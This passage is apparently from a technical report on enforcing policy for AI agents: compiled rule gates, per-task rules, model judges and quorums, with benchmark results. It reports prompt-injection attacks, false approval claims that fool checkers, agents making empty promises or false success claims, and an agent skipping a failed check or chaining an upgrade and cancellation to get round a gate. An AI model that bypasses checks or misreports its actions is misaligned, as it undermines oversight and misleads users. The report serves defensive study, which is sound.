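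Both gates followed their rule. The error arose because time passed between reading the total and adding to it. A gate that only reads, as in Reddy and colleagues' definition, cannot prevent this error by itself. Some component has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Agent A's $45,000 would then already be in the ledger when the software checked agent B's request for $60,000 and rejected it.

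Sterling's remedy is to let the agents only propose changes to the shared state. A single "meta-agent" reviews the proposals, and only it can make changes. Despite its name, it decides using a fixed checklist of conditions that must always hold, such as staying within budget. It records every decision, and the reason for any refusal, in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Sterling proves that no sequence of proposals can break the listed conditions, even if an attacker controls what the agents propose. The proof covers the design, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs and still needs other safeguards.

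The budget rule doesn't determine which request should take priority. If agent A asks first, it gets its $45,000 and agent B gets nothing, even if B's purchase is more urgent.

If a payment fails and the ledger doesn't release the money reserved for it, the available budget shrinks and the software starts rejecting legitimate requests. Reservations can expire automatically, but then a slow payment may go through after another agent has spent the money. The ledger should therefore release a reservation only when the payment system confirms that the payment has failed or been cancelled.

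## Writing the rules that gates enforce

A gate can run without errors and still enforce the wrong rule, as Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate did. A company's engineers can write the rules by hand, a compiler can translate the written policy into rules once, or a language model can write new rules for each task. The method affects who can introduce an error and when anyone is likely to find it.

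| Source of the rules | Who can introduce an error | When someone is likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| People, by hand | The policy's author, or the engineer who codes it | In review or testing, or after launch when customers complain |
| A compiler, once per policy | The policy's author, the model that translates it, or the compiler's developers | Before launch if an automatic check catches it, otherwise after |
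| A model, once per task | A user who makes a vague request, the model, or an attacker whose text the model reads | During the task if the rule blocks something legitimate, but possibly never if it allows something harmful |

### Why translation goes wrong

People make serious mistakes when they set permissions by hand. *Reparo* (2026) gives an example from 2023. Microsoft researchers meant to share one dataset, but the permission they attached gave full control of an internal storage account and exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data.

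A language model can translate a policy much faster, but its mistakes are hard to see. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave a model 372 statements about who may do what and asked for code in Rego, a common language for access rules. The model's code compiled, met style rules and passed tests for only 15.3% of the statements. It failed to enforce 62.5% of the prohibitions and left out the ownership condition in 60% of the permissions that had one.

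Models also broadened permissions, for example by turning "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. Code with this error compiles and runs, so the engineer sees no error message. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy raised the success rate to 50.3% by having the model first break each statement into parts, such as the person, the action and the condition, and then limiting it to terms the organisation had defined.

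### How NOMOS compiles a policy

The developers of NOMOS treat a model's translation as untrusted. As *NOMOS* describes, their compiler makes four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. For each rule, it names the tools to guard and picks a condition from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy". It repeats this five times because its answers vary.
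3. Ordinary code checks whether each candidate could work, and repairs or rejects those that couldn't. It then merges duplicates and drops any rule that only a minority of the five runs produced.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and logs every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model can only write rules of the form "block when this condition holds". An earlier version let it phrase rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy allowed.

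The third pass caught a deadlock in the retail rules. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation by looking up their user ID, either by email or by name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two tools that look up user IDs, so the agent could not have authenticated anyone or used any tool.

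To catch this, the compiler compares the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition, and stops the rule from blocking any tool that appears in both lists. The repaired rule still guards ten tools but no longer blocks the two lookups. But the compiler checks one rule at a time, so it misses a pair of rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other's condition.

The third pass found these defects among the candidates:

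| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires the customer's approval for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and the compiler cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
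| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five runs, and the compiler ended up with 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Using a stronger model did not remove the problem. A leading commercial model wrote a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the passenger authenticated, although the simulated airline has no authentication tool.

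### What the compiled rules achieved

The NOMOS evaluation checked the changes the agent made in τ²-Bench against a separate set of hand-written rules. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of changes broke a rule without a gate, compared with 2.6% with the compiled gate. In the retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

Part of the airline improvement came from the agent making fewer changes: 116 with the gate, compared with 353 without it. The starting rates also depend on how strictly one reads the policy's requirement for a "yes" from the customer. They fall to 36.8% and 13.6% if one "yes" can cover several announced changes. The agent used Gemma, a small open model. A company with a stronger model would probably start with fewer violations and gain less from the gate.

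The gate did not clearly change how often the agent completed a task on a single attempt. The success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% for the shop, and both differences could be due to chance. But the airline agent became more consistent. Its estimated chance of succeeding on three attempts in a row rose from 23% to 37%.

The developers also used their hand-written rules as a gate, and the agent completed 42.8% of airline tasks, slightly fewer than with the compiled rules. They had little reason to perfect the hand-written set, so this is weak evidence that compilers write better rules than people, but it does suggest that a cheap compilation can produce usable rules.

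Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One restricts where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. A missing rule produces no rejections or error messages, so a company could run the gate for months without noticing.

### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all the structural checks and still be absurd. A telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS's compiler turned this into a rule against sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

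The developers caught this by applying the rules to recordings of an agent that had worked without a gate. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, they counted the calls that each rule would have refused. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had also attached the same condition to the tool that reconnects a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The company could therefore remove the condition from the payment request tool and keep it on the reconnection tool.

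The replay flags a rule that would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. This test takes little work because the recordings already exist, but it can miss rules that are wrong less often. It also can't check rules for tools that the recorded agent never used successfully. Some of the refusals the replay counts are correct, since the benchmark may count a conversation as successful even if the agent broke a rule.

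### The cost to legitimate tasks

Compiled rules can block legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on information it finds for itself. AgentDojo has no written policies, so NOMOS's developers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas and compiled them. A central rule in each policy let the agent act only on targets the user had named, such as a particular payee or email address. The banking policy also allowed payees already in the account's history.

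| Area | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% and 3.6% | 75.0% and 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% and 0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% and 0% | 87.5% and 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% and 0% | 90.5% and 14.3% |

The travel and banking losses could be due to chance, but the Slack loss is real and would make the agent nearly useless. A typical Slack request is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The user doesn't give the article's address, so the agent has to find it in a message, just as it would find an attacker's link, and the rule applies equally to both.

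The airline agent is closer to the banking case. Passengers usually identify the booking they want to change, and the airline's database holds most of the other facts. A policy for an assistant that handles someone's whole inbox would need a different approach.

### Writing rules for each task

A general-purpose assistant needs permission to send money when its user asks it to refund a friend, but not when the user asks it to summarize an inbox. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or neither. Conseca, which Baracaldo discusses, avoids this by writing a new policy for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) explains that the model that writes the policy receives only trusted information.

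*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model first writes a rule that allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that also let the agent read emails and post to Slack.

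Before the new rules take effect, a solver determines whether they would allow any tool call that the old ones did not. A solver is software that can settle such questions for all possible calls without trying them one by one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The software can tighten the rules by itself but needs approval to loosen them. If one of the emails contains an order to forward the inbox to an attacker, it might fool the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. The solver would classify that rule as a loosening, and the approver could reject it.

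In Shi and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even when the software automatically approved every change that loosened the rules. None succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every such change. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. But a user who approves a bad change, or starts with an ambiguous request, can still give the agent too much access.

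Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write most of the rules before the agent reads anything. The model that writes them sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so an attacker's email cannot influence it. The difficulty is that the request may not contain the facts the rules need. If the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", the model does not know who that was. Sapien's rules can instead specify where to find the answer. In its notation, a simplified policy for this request could be:

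```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_recent_sender),
           amount=PREDICATE(is_recent_amount))
```

The agent must list the transactions first, and the software stores the result under the name `past`. The dot means "then". The two predicates are short Python functions, also written by the model, that look for the proposed recipient and amount among last week's transactions. Even this policy is slightly too loose, because it checks the recipient and the amount separately, so the agent could pay one sender the amount another had sent.

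Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", contain almost no information about what the agent will need to do. In this example, Sapien lets the agent fetch the list, then has the model write the remaining rules from its contents. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the rules, although the user did ask the agent to follow the list.

Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. Sapien's rules blocked 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of allowed tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, the rules blocked 65%, compared with 32% for the list. Most of the attacks that got through changed the content of a message or file, which ordinary code cannot evaluate.

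Across four models, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without rules. Some of these failures came from wrong guesses about data the model could not see. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". An error like this becomes visible when the task fails, but if the rules are too loose, the task succeeds and nobody has a reason to check them. Writing the rules also took 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, which is a long wait for customer requests such as cancelling a flight.

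### Progent and NOMOS on the same banking tasks

NOMOS's developers ran both systems on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using Gemma for the agent and for Progent's rule-writing:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed during an attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

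The comparison favours NOMOS in some ways. Its developers wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. They could test only the automatic version of Progent, because Progent's public code includes no hand-written rules. The gap between the two systems when there was no attack could also be due to chance, because there were so few tasks.

Nine of the 16 successful attacks on Progent involved the request to "pay the bill, like last month", which does not contain the payee's account number. Rules based on the request could not limit the payment to the right account, so a payment to the attacker's account got through.

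The NOMOS rule came from the banking policy, which allows payments only to people the user has named or who appear in the account's history. The history included last month's payee but not the attacker. A Sapien-style rule could also have handled this by looking up last month's payment, but the comparison did not include Sapien.

NOMOS did worse when the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The legitimate account number appeared only in that file, so the gate refused the real payment along with the attacker's. Relying on the history has risks too. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the attack tricked the agent into paying somebody already in the history. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the money did not go to the attacker. A real attacker might first send the customer a small sum to get into the history.

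### Drafting rules from examples

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, recordings of ordinary tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver searches for any case in which the rules would break a stated security requirement, and the model revises the rules until the solver finds none. Administrators then review the rules, which stay fixed once the agent is running.

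On AgentDyn, with the strongest of the four models tested, the agent completed 60% of ordinary tasks under ActGov, compared with 77% without a defence and 22% with Progent. Attacks on the agent using ActGov succeeded 0.7% of the time. ActGov had an advantage because its rules came from other examples in the same benchmark. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues instead used rules drafted for AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of the tasks. An airline that bought a ready-made set of rules could likewise block attacks but find that its agent completes few ordinary tasks.

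The solver's proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, and it assumes that the facts given to the rules are correct. While the agent is running, a language model supplies some of those facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model labels an attacker's account number as the user's own, the rules will produce the wrong verdict even though the proof is valid.

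### Testing whether a rule matches the policy

In τ²-Bench, the airline's policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. NOMOS's compiler turned the prohibition into a rule that blocked every use of the flight-changing tool on a basic economy booking. The same tool changes cabins, so the gate also blocked upgrades that the policy allows.

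The gate correctly enforced a rule that was wrong. The developers checked 228 airline refusals against their own hand-written rules, which contained the same mistake, and all 228 looked correct. They found the error only after another language model reviewed some of the refusals and they compared its objections with the booking records.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats checking the rules as a separate job from enforcing them. One of its checks, coverage, tests whether every requirement in the policy has at least one rule. This could have revealed the two missing retail clauses, but the faulty basic economy rule would have passed because its clause had a rule.

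Engineers can also write test cases with known answers. For the 24-hour cancellation rule, they would try a booking made 23 hours and 59 minutes ago and another made 24 hours and one minute ago. A language model can write hundreds of such cases quickly, but *Reparo* warns that they may be wrong or leave parts of the policy untested. A model that misreads a clause when writing the rule may well misread it the same way when writing the test.

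Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. An engineer breaks a rule on purpose, for example by changing a 24-hour limit to 48 hours, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them covers the time limit. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes eight kinds of deliberate error, such as deleting a permission or swapping one action for another. The exercise exposed a gap in the researchers' own checking software that they had missed before releasing the software.

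Another method is to translate the finished rule back into English and compare it with the original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this back-translation caught 26 of the 31 errors that remained in the model's rules. In the five it missed, the rule had dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Back-translation could also miss a cancellation rule that lost the words "if the trip has not begun".

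In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer settles what the policy means before a model writes the final rules. In the paper's example, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If "band member" is treated as a general role assigned to users, members of any band could download it. The policy should instead check whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. A later check that relies on the same wrong definition of "band member" cannot detect the mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it at the start.

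The reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves small pieces of the policy one at a time. Software combines the approved pieces into a minimum set of actions that the final rules must allow and a maximum set that they may allow. For the airline, the minimum would include cancelling an unflown business-class ticket, and the maximum would exclude cancelling any trip that has begun. If the policy doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the software sends the question to the reviewer.

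A solver then checks the final rules against both limits for every possible request, which no set of test cases can do. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, this process produced an equivalent policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the rules directly.

The process also makes rules easier to maintain, because the software links each approved piece to the sentence it came from. If the airline extended its cancellation window to 48 hours, a reviewer would need to approve only the pieces that depend on the sentence about that window. The software could then produce new rules and check them against the updated limits.

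## Checking what the agent says, and using models as checkers

A gate checks tool calls, but an agent can also cost a company money with words alone, by giving bad advice or promising a refund the customer isn't due. Code can check some parts of a statement against records. For the rest, the company needs a person or a learned checker.

### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline page it linked to ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary fare and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

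The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

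The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada also never supplied the fare conditions it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better in another court. The chatbot's answer still cost the airline about as much as a wrongful refund would have. No gate could have prevented this loss, because the chatbot only answered a question.

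### What code can check in a statement

Suppose the airline's agent writes: "I've cancelled your booking. You'll get $480 back by 22 May, and I'll email you when it arrives. Your insurance should cover the hotel."

| Part of the reply | What code can compare it with |
|---|---|
| "I've cancelled your booking" | The harness's log of successful tool calls |
| "$480" | The payment ledger |
| "by 22 May" | Today's date plus the airline's published refund time |
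| "I'll email you when it arrives" | The agent's list of tools, and whether it will run again without a new message |
| "Your insurance should cover the hotel" | Nothing, because the answer depends on the wording of the insurance and the reason for the claim |

The comparisons are easy once software has found the claims, but finding them in free text is harder. Pattern matching can find "$480" but may not identify which booking it refers to. One solution is to let the model choose a message template and have the harness fill in the amount and date from the records. Another is to have a language model extract the claims into named fields for code to check, but the code won't check any claim the model misses.

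Code can also confirm that a cited page exists and that a quotation appears on it word for word, but it can't determine whether the page supports the claim. Air Canada's chatbot would have passed a citation check, since its link led to the right page.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) counts it as a violation when an agent reports something that did not happen or makes a promise that no record supports. In one task, a user asks the agent to record an authorisation for an employee, and the software refuses the change. The agent should then report that it recorded nothing. This kind of honesty matters more when there is a gate, because an agent may tell a passenger that it has cancelled a booking when the gate has blocked the call.

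*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the agent runs only when the user writes. A language model first extracts each promise, including who must act and when. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent has a suitable tool and, if so, whether the agent called it. The code does not check the details, so a promise to send a reminder on Tuesday passes even if the agent sets it for Thursday.

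Tang and colleagues tested 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent. Four small open models with no tools made an empty promise or a false claim in 45.9% of their replies. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, but it judged the replies, including its own. More than half of the requests came from hand-written templates because real chat logs contained almost no such requests, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary conversations.

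Telling the small models about their limits nearly halved the failures in cases where the models had no suitable tool, but made no difference where they had a scheduling tool and did not use it. Running the checker on every reply and rewriting the ones it flagged removed more failures than strict instructions did, and caused fewer needless refusals. The checker agreed fairly well with human reviewers, and its mistakes were mostly false alarms.

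### How a learned checker reaches a verdict

A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score, such as 0.8 for "probably a violation". The developer picks a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable text. A language-model judge receives written instructions along with the material to check, and returns a verdict. The wording of the instructions partly determines how strict the judge is, so telling it to block when in doubt has much the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold.

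Anthropic uses a model judge in Claude Code to decide whether the agent may run commands that could do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the reason, and reports that users had been accepting 93% of the agent's requests. The judge first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

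| | False blocks among 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses among 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Misses among 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can release actions that the quick check blocked but can't catch those the quick check let through, so it can only add misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

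Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with this judge, but considers it a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off approvals. The judge has since replaced approval prompts as the default on individual and team plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026.

The same judge did far worse in a stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The researchers varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The system let through 81% of the 142 actions it should have blocked, and blocked 20% of the 111 legitimate ones. This was partly because Claude Code's fixed rules allow some kinds of action automatically, so 93 of the 253 actions never reached the judge. Among the 160 it did review, the judge still missed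 70% of the bad ones. A company therefore can't assume that a published error rate will hold for its own agent and customers.

### What the checker should read

Anthropic's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the judge into approving an action, and text planted in a web page from reaching the judge. Showing the judge the omitted material as well made it worse at catching overstepping. It missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

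PolicyGuard, the model-based checker that Kang and colleagues propose for customer-service agents, reads the whole conversation because a passenger's "yes" means little without the question before it. When they removed the conversation from the checker's input, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it should have changed a booking.

A checker that reads everything is easier to deceive. Without an attack, an agent using PolicyGuard reliably refused all 24 airline requests that broke the policy. When the researchers added a false claim of a supervisor's approval, the agent reliably refused 21, compared with 18 for an agent without a checker.

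PolicyGuard runs only when the agent tries to change data, so it would not have caught the Air Canada chatbot's answer or any other promise made without a tool call.

### How model judges compare with rules

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, gave the same facts to three kinds of checker: formal logic rules, a hand-written system of risk scores and thresholds (a heuristic), and an open language model. The checkers had to decide which of 16 software tools an agent could safely install. Eight tools were harmless, and the other eight were altered copies of real tools with hidden malicious behaviour. With the most detailed evidence, they did as follows:

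| Checker | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Heuristic | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Language model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

In a second test, the checkers decided whether to allow particular actions in 20 scenarios, and all three got every one right. Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios and the policy together, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that each checker applied the policy as intended. The language model did as well as code at applying clear rules to prepared facts. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, it had to work them out for itself and got 15 right, with four false blocks and one miss.

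PolicyGuard did better than the Python checks on the same airline tasks in τ²-Bench. The last column adds its results to the earlier figures for success in all four runs of a task:

| Agent's model | No checker | Python checks | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

A separate checker seems to matter, since GPT-5.4 reached only 50% when it reviewed its own proposed calls using the same policy and checklist. PolicyGuard helped much less outside the airline tasks, raising GPT-5.4's success rate by about one percentage point on both the benchmark's retail tasks and its telephone-company tasks.

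Model judges can also get simple facts wrong. In an audit described in *NOMOS*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed about 160 tool calls and disagreed with hand-written rules on 77. The judge was wrong about recorded facts in 30 of those cases. In four, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour cancellation window. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, but three were real violations that the rules had missed. A developer can avoid some of these errors by having code do the date arithmetic and give the judge the result.

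### Two checkers that miss the same errors

If one checker misses too much, a company can add another and block anything that either of them rejects. The result depends on how much their misses overlap:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose checkers A and B each miss 10% of wrongful refunds. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrongful refunds will get past both. But if B misses half of the refunds that A missed, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% will get past both, which is 50 out of every 1,000 instead of 10.

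The second checker can also wrongly block legitimate refunds. If each checker wrongly blocks 2% of them, together they block between 2% and 4%. Since most refunds are legitimate, the errors it adds may outnumber the wrongful refunds it catches.

Researchers often measure the overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each checker misses a share p, then:

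P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.44 gives the 5% in the example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, close to the 0.44 in the example. At 0.39, the two refund checkers would both miss about 4.5%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

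Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote among the nine was no better than the best single model, except for a 0.2-point difference on one of three datasets. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, though, because Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human reviewers, who were divided on many items.

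Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. For the refund checkers, those correlations would mean joint misses of 5.8% and 4.1%.

A gate and a model judge may make fewer of the same mistakes than two models do, because they tend to fail for different reasons. The gate fails when its rule or data is wrong, and the judge fails when it misreads a sentence or a date. In *NOMOS*, for example, only a model's objections revealed the faulty basic economy rule.

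### A quorum of different models

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, try to reduce the overlap by design. Their system is for agents that manage cloud servers, where a command can be permitted and correctly formed but still delete a company's only backup. It handles each proposed change in five steps:

1. The agent submits the change in a structured form, with the evidence behind it.
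2. Software scores the possible harm, using factors such as how many resources the change affects and whether anyone can reverse it. It then selects two, four or seven model judges. It mixes model families and roles, such as security auditor and backup reviewer, and avoids pairs whose past errors were too similar.
3. Each judge reads the proposal and votes. None of them can change anything on the servers.
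4. Software adds up the approvals, giving more weight to judges with more authority and a better record. Riskier changes need a higher total. A confident rejection from a judge in a critical role vetoes the change, whatever the total.
5. A gate verifies the signed votes before it carries out the change.

He and Yu tested the design on 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, running each one five times:

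| Checker | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Quorum of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The copies of one model did no better than the agent alone, which fits Kohli's findings. The quorum's 0.3% rate of unsafe approvals looks much better than Kohli's results would suggest, but a majority vote needs most of the judges to flag a problem, whereas the veto needs only one. The judges also check for different things. Giving them all the same generic role raised the rate to 14.8%, and removing the veto raised it to 3.7%.

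The test probably overstates how well the design works. He and Yu generated the changes from templates, and some of the dangers closely match the judges' roles. For example, one judge reviews backups, and one template deletes the only working backup. The fixed rules also had no access to the agent's written evidence. When He and Yu simulated judges whose errors were perfectly correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%.

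### The cost, and when it is worth paying

Model judges take time and money on every decision. *NOMOS* compares its compiled gate with its own version of PolicyGuard, which uses a model as the checker. Simulated airline conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with the checker and 21.3 seconds with the gate, so the checker made them 74% longer. The checker made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, one for each attempted change, while the gate made none and took a few microseconds per decision. Task success rates were similar. When a smaller local model was the checker, the share of tasks the agent completed in all five runs was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate.

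He and Yu's quorum took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds in a typical case, depending on how risky the change was. That delay is small for a change to a company's servers, but a chatbot that paused for four seconds before every sentence would annoy its users. The riskiest changes also used about ten times as many tokens as the least risky ones.

A learned checker is still the best choice when the verdict depends on what words mean and can't be settled by looking up a record. It can check whether a passenger agreed to a change, or whether a reply contradicts the airline's own rules. A current model would very likely have detected the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the bereavement page if it had been given both. Learned checkers also suit general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, especially if the alternative is a person who approves nearly everything.

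Even in those cases, the airline should keep its gates, but it doesn't need to send every reply to a judge. A simple keyword filter could pick out replies that mention refunds, fares, deadlines or legal rights, so a passenger asking about baggage doesn't have to wait.

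## What happens when a check rejects, breaks or is bypassed

After a check returns its verdict, the software still has to act on it. Suppose the gate rejects a call to cancel an uninsured economy ticket because the passenger booked it 45 hours ago. The airline can respond in five ways:

| Response | What happens to the cancellation |
|---|---|
| Stop | The harness ends the attempt and shows a standard refusal |
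| Return the reason | The agent explains the rule to the passenger and can offer to move the flight instead |
| Repair the call | Software looks for a similar call that the rules allow |
| Fall back | The harness leaves the booking unchanged and gives the passenger a form that goes to staff |
| Ask a person | A member of staff reviews the case and may make an exception |

Returning the reason is usually the most helpful response, but the agent may try to get around the rejection. In a case from Anthropic's internal log, a software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The airline's agent could upgrade the economy ticket to business class, which is cancellable, and then cancel it, and the gate would allow both calls.

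When Claude Code rejects an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. These limits stop an agent that keeps trying, but the airline's agent needs only two calls to get around the cancellation rule.

The airline could instead record that this booking is not refundable and have the gate apply that record after any upgrade. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend letting users of coding agents reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They base this on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

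*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of the last response in Amazon's agent service. A person can approve the proposed action as it stands, or take back control to change it or add information. The second suits a rejected cancellation better, because staff might prefer to offer a travel credit.

### What LeanGuard's tests found

*LEANGUARD* compares rejections with and without a reason. The developers tested five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-Bench. Each model attempted each task once in each of three set-ups:

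| Set-up | Forbidden calls carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | At least 33 | 72.7% |
| Gate that only says it blocked the call | 0 | 68.9% |
| Gate that also returns the broken rule and a hint | 0 | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the same rules determine which calls run and which count as forbidden. The figure of 33 is a minimum, because the developers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. Those calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, so even these fairly small models rarely carried out a call that broke the coded rules.

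The drop in average success from 72.7% to 70.9% could easily be due to chance, but the effect differed between the simulated businesses. With reasons, success rose by about 2.5 percentage points on the airline and telephone tasks and fell by 7.9 on the retail tasks. One retail rule was stricter than the shop's written policy, which may explain part of that drop.

Reasons also made agents less repetitive. After a bare rejection, agents made the same call again and got another rejection 30% of the time, compared with 22% when they received a reason. The share of rejected actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is low partly because many of the rejected calls had no remedy:

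| What would have put the call right | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Using one of the agent's own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Taking an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Changing the arguments | 252 |
| Getting the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already complete | 191 |
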